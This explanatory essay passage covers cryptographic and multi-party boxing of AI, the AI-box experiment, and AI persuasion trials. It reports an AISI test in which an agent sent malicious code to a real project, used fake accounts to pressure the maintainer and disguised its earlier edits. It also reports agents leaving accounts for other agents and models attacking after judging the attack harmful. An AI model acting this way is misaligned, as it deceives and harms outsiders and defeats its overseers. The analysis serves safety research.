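Each operation on encrypted data adds a little random error, or noise. Before the noise becomes too great, the computer has to run a slow cleaning step called bootstrapping. Encrypted data also take up far more space. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculated that Llama-3-8B, a small language model with 8 billion weights, would need 112 terabytes of memory to run under encryption. They reduced this more than a hundredfold by storing the weights more compactly, and their system processed an encrypted prompt in 43 seconds.

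Later systems have made the work faster. Themis (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) processed a prompt of 128 tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, in about six minutes on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. An earlier method took 28 minutes on the same chip. Two months later, TurboFHE (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took about a minute and a half.

After reading the prompt, the model generates its reply one token at a time, and *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took just under 100 seconds per token.

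| System | Task with Llama-3-8B | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | Read 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 seconds |
| TurboFHE | Read 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| TurboFHE | Read 128 tokens | Eight RTX PRO 6000 chips | 21.6 seconds |
| Cachemir | Write one token | Graphics chip | Just under 100 seconds |

Without encryption, an H100 could process the prompt in roughly a hundredth of a second, so TurboFHE is about 10,000 times slower. To generate each token, the unencrypted chip has to read all 16 gigabytes of weights, which takes about 5 milliseconds. Cachemir takes 100 seconds per token, about 20,000 times as long. At that speed, a 200-word reply would take more than seven hours.

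These figures understate how slowly a box would run. All four systems protect a customer's question from the company running the model, so they leave the model's weights unencrypted. Christiano's scheme encrypts the AI as well, and multiplying two encrypted numbers is slower than multiplying an encrypted number by an ordinary one. Leading models are also much larger, and if the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would take about three and a half hours per token. Many large models save work by using only some of their weights for each token, but a computer can't determine which weights to skip without reading the data.

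*FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) argues from such slowdowns that cryptographic boxing will not arrive in time to matter. It puts the slowdown at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times, and says special chips might reduce it to between 10 and 100 times, given several breakthroughs. The recent results fall inside the first range. But the post also cites nine seconds for multiplying two encrypted numbers, which is a poor guide to the speed of a whole model. Reading 128 tokens takes about a trillion multiplications, which at nine seconds each would take nearly 300,000 years. TurboFHE finishes in a minute and a half because its encryption packs thousands of numbers together so that they can be processed at once.

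Even so, with a 10,000-fold slowdown, a search for a plan that normally takes a day would take 27 years. One sceptic, replying to *AI Safety Bounty for Practical Homomorphic Encryption*, wrote that even a tenfold slowdown would probably be too much, and that ordinary protection against side channels would be far less burdensome. The sceptic also expected widely used AI systems to cause serious trouble long before anyone relied on one confined this strictly. Dalrymple's view is compatible with this, since he treats encryption as optional.

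### Terrisse's three distant computers

Homomorphic encryption also depends on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. A superintelligence might be better at such problems than any cryptographer. According to L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test*, Claude Mythos Preview has already found new theoretical weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms, although these weaknesses do not threaten systems in use.

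In 2023 Terrisse, then a student, set out to build a box that did not depend on unproved assumptions. Terrisse planned to use a published form of encryption for quantum computers that supposedly offered perfect secrecy and little loss of speed, but showed in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* that the method leaked information. One of its basic operations flips a second bit only if the first bit is 1. If the encrypted data stayed the same after this operation, an observer could tell that the first bit was 0. Terrisse's repair supports some operations, but not enough to run every program. Cryptographers have proved that perfectly secure quantum encryption able to run any program would be impractically slow.

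*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Terrisse, 2026) replaces this plan with secure multi-party computation, a technique from the 1980s. The keepers split the AI's program and data among at least three computers, so that no single computer can learn anything about either.

To share the number 7 among three computers, for example, someone could draw a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7. If the line rises by 4 at each step, its heights at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 11, 15 and 19. Each computer gets one of these heights. Infinitely many lines pass through any one point, so a single computer cannot work out where the line crosses the axis, but two computers together could.

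The computers can add secrets without revealing them. Suppose they share the number 5 using a line that falls by 1 at each step, so its heights are 4, 3 and 2. Each computer adds its two heights, which gives 15, 18 and 21. These lie on a line that starts at 12, the sum of 7 and 5. Real systems do arithmetic within a limited set of numbers, so that one height reveals nothing about the secret. Multiplication turns the line into a curve, and the computers have to exchange messages to get back to a line.

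In Terrisse's demonstration, the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, ran only three times slower than usual, but all three sets of numbers were on the same computer. In a real box the machines would have to be far apart, because two that picked up each other's signals could together reveal the secret. Terrisse recommends at least a kilometre but says this may not be enough.

Messages take longer to arrive when the computers are farther apart. A calculation that needed a million consecutive rounds of messages would spend about 3 seconds waiting for them if the computers were a kilometre apart, and about 12 hours if they were on opposite sides of the Earth. Nobody has shown how a large language model would perform when run this way. The method also assumes that every computer follows the protocol, so the keepers would have to guard three sites instead of one.

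### After decryption

Either kind of cryptographic box would protect the AI's calculations from the machines that carry them out. A technician with full control of one machine could not read the AI's thoughts or copy usable weights from it. This would be much better than an ordinary data centre, where a running model's weights may be unencrypted in memory.

Encryption would also prevent Guillotine's supervising software from inspecting the model's calculations as they happen, as it is meant to do. The keepers could run this monitor in encrypted form too and decrypt only its warnings, but this would take more computation, and they could not look further without using the key.

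Jayashankar and colleagues point out that encryption alone does not show that the computer did the work correctly. A faulty or compromised machine could return the wrong result. Dalrymple's proof certificates would help guard against this.

Whoever holds the secret key decides which of the AI's outputs are decrypted. *FHE Can't Save Us* warns that this could give a few people dangerous power over a superintelligence, and suggests dividing the key so that several countries or institutions have to agree before anyone can decrypt the result. This would make it harder for one person to release the AI, but people would still have to read its answers, and encryption would not make those answers any less persuasive once decrypted.

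## People as a way out: the AI-box experiment and a 2026 test

However well the hardware and software work, people still have to read a confined AI's answers, repair its machines and decide when to relax the rules. An AI that won over the right person could escape without finding a flaw in the software. There is little direct evidence about how likely this is, and the oldest comes from a role-playing game called the AI-box experiment.

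### Yudkowsky's game

Yudkowsky devised the AI-box experiment in 2002 for people who said they could simply refuse to let an AI out. One player plays the AI, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. They exchange typed messages for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to release the AI before time runs out. Otherwise, the gatekeeper wins.

The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI player doesn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or by persuading them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist in any way, including by refusing to be convinced. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

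Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He would have paid them $10 and $20 if they had kept him confined, but both released him. In a 2008 essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he wrote that he had since played three more games, against people who offered much larger stakes. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped.

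Other people have played since. Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* and proposed rule changes, partly to make gatekeepers pay attention. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of losing.

These games are weak evidence of how people guarding a real AI would behave. Yudkowsky won three of five, which is consistent with a true chance of winning anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were volunteers, and in the first two games they stood to lose no more than $20 by releasing the AI. Players are also more likely to write about a game if the result is surprising.

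Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument that would also work on someone guarding a real machine, or to one that made sense only in a game. They also cannot rule out a private deal. Yudkowsky required secrecy because anyone who read a transcript could say that the argument would not have convinced them. He accepts that the results are "strictly anecdotal evidence".

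Having a person play the AI could mislead in either direction. A superintelligence should be far more persuasive than any person, so the games may understate the danger. But the human player also gets help that a real AI would not. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is" and the rules treat the cure as genuine, whereas a real AI would have to find one.

The games still count against the claim that a keeper can always say no. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to box a superhuman AI and could not imagine it persuading them. If one such person let him out, a keeper's confidence beforehand is not a reliable sign that they will refuse. The two gatekeepers who beat him show that people can refuse, at least when the persuader is human.

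The rules also leave out most of what a careful laboratory would do. They give one person both the power and the authority to release the AI, and they forbid committees. Yudkowsky suggested variants in which the AI must convince a majority of several gatekeepers, or in which the gatekeeper has the power to release it but not the authority. In another variant, the AI can also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a harmful gift. This last variant comes closest to the danger in Dalrymple's design, where people expect to take plans out of the box.

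### Persuasion and phishing by current models

Controlled trials give more reliable numbers, though for easier targets. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 adults in Britain. The participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the models tried to change their minds.

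A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, changed people's views about 41% more than a 200-word message did, a difference of roughly 3 points. The most persuasive setup the researchers could build moved people's views by an average of 16 points compared with a control group, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. About two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

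For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) ran an online quiz with 1,242 participants, in which either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer quiz takers towards particular answers. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding, but the model still succeeded 7.6 percentage points more often.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Of the people who got an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked on its link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% for emails that AI produced with a person's help. With about 25 people in each group, the trial cannot detect small differences between AI and the experts,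 but both clearly did much better than the ordinary emails.

All three trials used models that are now well behind the best, so the results are more likely to understate than overstate what today's models could do. Their implications for a keeper are less clear, because the participants were strangers to the system, had little at stake, and had no instructions to resist. Changing an opinion about taxes or clicking on a link is a much smaller step than helping a machine escape from a guarded building. A trained keeper knows that the AI may be hostile, has a written rule against releasing it, and can treat any request for help as a reason to call a colleague.

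On the other hand, the participants met the AI only briefly, whereas a keeper might work with it for years. If it had a 1% chance of winning a keeper over each week, independently of other weeks, its chance over a year would be

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%.

Averages can also be misleading, because a confined AI needs to move one person a long way, whereas a political campaign needs only to move many people a little. The trials do not measure how the most susceptible person in a carefully chosen team would respond.

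Technical knowledge may not protect that person. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer testing the company's LaMDA chatbot, became convinced that it was sentient. He published conversations with it, invited a lawyer to represent it, and lost his job. He broke Google's confidentiality rules on its behalf, but he did not copy the model or free it. LaMDA was far less capable than current models, and there is no sign that it was trying to recruit anyone.

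### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to manipulate real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The test was a common type of security exercise in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and found that an agent had gone far beyond the exercise.

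That agent was Claude Mythos 5. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

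The maintainer refused the code. Someone else suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment designed for such code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

This run was the worst of ten in which agents acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of them to Mythos 5, out of 43 runs. The tenth was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or told them not to. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. This explains only part of the behaviour, which also occurred in runs with adequate instructions.

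AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It reports that no agent tried to break out of the test environment. The incident therefore shows what a system may do with internet access, but not how well confinement would work. Inside Dalrymple's box, Mythos 5 could not have opened an account or written to a stranger. It could have tried to influence only the people who see its output, and they would know that the output came from an AI.

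One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. Schroeder de Witt warned that separate agents might coordinate without first agreeing on a plan. Keepers who run several copies of a system should therefore ensure that no copy can leave anything for the next, as Lampson required of confined programs in 1973.

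### Replaying the attack

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 understood that its target was real. During the attack, the model had described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet connection.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would be acceptable.

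After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. But in every observed trial where it continued the task, it attacked, even with all 16 additions. With a further section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Other models also did things they said would be harmful. Of the seven models in the replays, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. Asking a confined system what it would do is therefore a poor way to decide whether to trust it, even if its answer is correct and sincere.

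Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing a task influences how a model judges the evidence. For instance, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although many human programmers use such tools. The researchers found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could therefore go ahead.

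They also tested eight models on 100 new simulated exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning for not trying.

| Model | Attempts to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
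| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it thought an attack would not work. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. OpenAI's later models attacked more often, although GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

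Anthropic's later models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. AISI says it cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from models recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

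Anthropic's next release, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not settled the matter. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the company's automated audits, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Until someone measures the effect, good behaviour in tests is a weak reason to give a system freer access to the people confining it.

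### Protecting the keepers

Most published defences try to limit what the AI can say to its keepers and do not count on the keepers' resolve. Dalrymple would have a program read the output first, and the strictest oracles may only choose from a fixed list of answers. The best reason to rely on procedure rather than resolve is that a keeper who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" has no argument to resist, whether the AI is a chatbot or a superintelligence.

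Another defence is to have few readers. If each of n readers has a chance p of being won over in a year, independently of the others, the chance that the AI wins over at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1%, P is about 5% for five readers and 63% for 100.

A small group has fewer people to notice that something is wrong, though, and in July people's suspicion stopped the malicious code. The keepers can regain some of that protection by requiring several people to approve a release, even if only one or two of them read the output. As the fake accounts suggest, an AI that can write messages may be able to imitate several people who agree with each other, so each approver should confirm the others' decisions in person or through a system that the AI cannot write to.

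The third defence, which Dalrymple's proposal also needs, is to keep readers away from the hardware. Yudkowsky's game depends on the person talking to the AI also being able to let it out, which this defence prevents. The AI has to persuade a reader, who then has to persuade a technician. If the first step has a 10% chance of success and the second 5%, the chance of both is 0.5%. The second step should be especially hard if technicians are forbidden to take requests from readers.

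These defences are difficult to combine with useful work. Oversight often means reading what a model writes, and Järviniemi and colleagues say that the model's written reasoning was crucial to understanding the July incident. If nobody may read free text from a confined AI, its keepers lose some of their best evidence about what it is trying to do. But the text may also mislead those who read it. Anthropic had a similar incident and found that one of its automated monitors would probably have missed it, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified.

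A reasonable compromise is to let a separate team read the AI's reasoning and report only a score or a warning to the decision-makers. The team could stop the system but not release it, so an AI that won them over could only get them to stay silent. That could still be dangerous, because the decision-makers would no longer hear about problems.

The separation may also fail because of the directors, who decide who may read the output, who may enter the building and when the rules can change. If the AI convinced a director, perhaps through an enthusiastic report from a reader, that director could relax the rules without breaking any of them. A long compulsory delay before any such change would give other people time to object, but it would help little if the laboratory's managers all wanted the same thing, such as a faster product.

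Nobody knows how persuasive a superintelligence would be. The trials measured much weaker systems, and training that protects keepers from human fraudsters might not protect them from a superintelligence. This concern is greatest when keepers talk freely with the AI and least when they see only a verdict. Procedures should therefore get stricter as the system becomes more capable, even though its owners will then most want to talk to it.

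Containment should not depend on a human keeper refusing to let the AI out. AISI drew a similar lesson about AI models from its own mistake, and its report says that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time, and is introducing monitors that can block an agent's actions during an exercise.

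Laboratories could look for weaknesses in their procedures before a superintelligence exists. They could hire skilled persuaders to play the AI against real staff who follow the real rules, and publish how often the staff released it. Even 100 games without a release would show only that a human persuader's chance of success was probably below about 3% per game.
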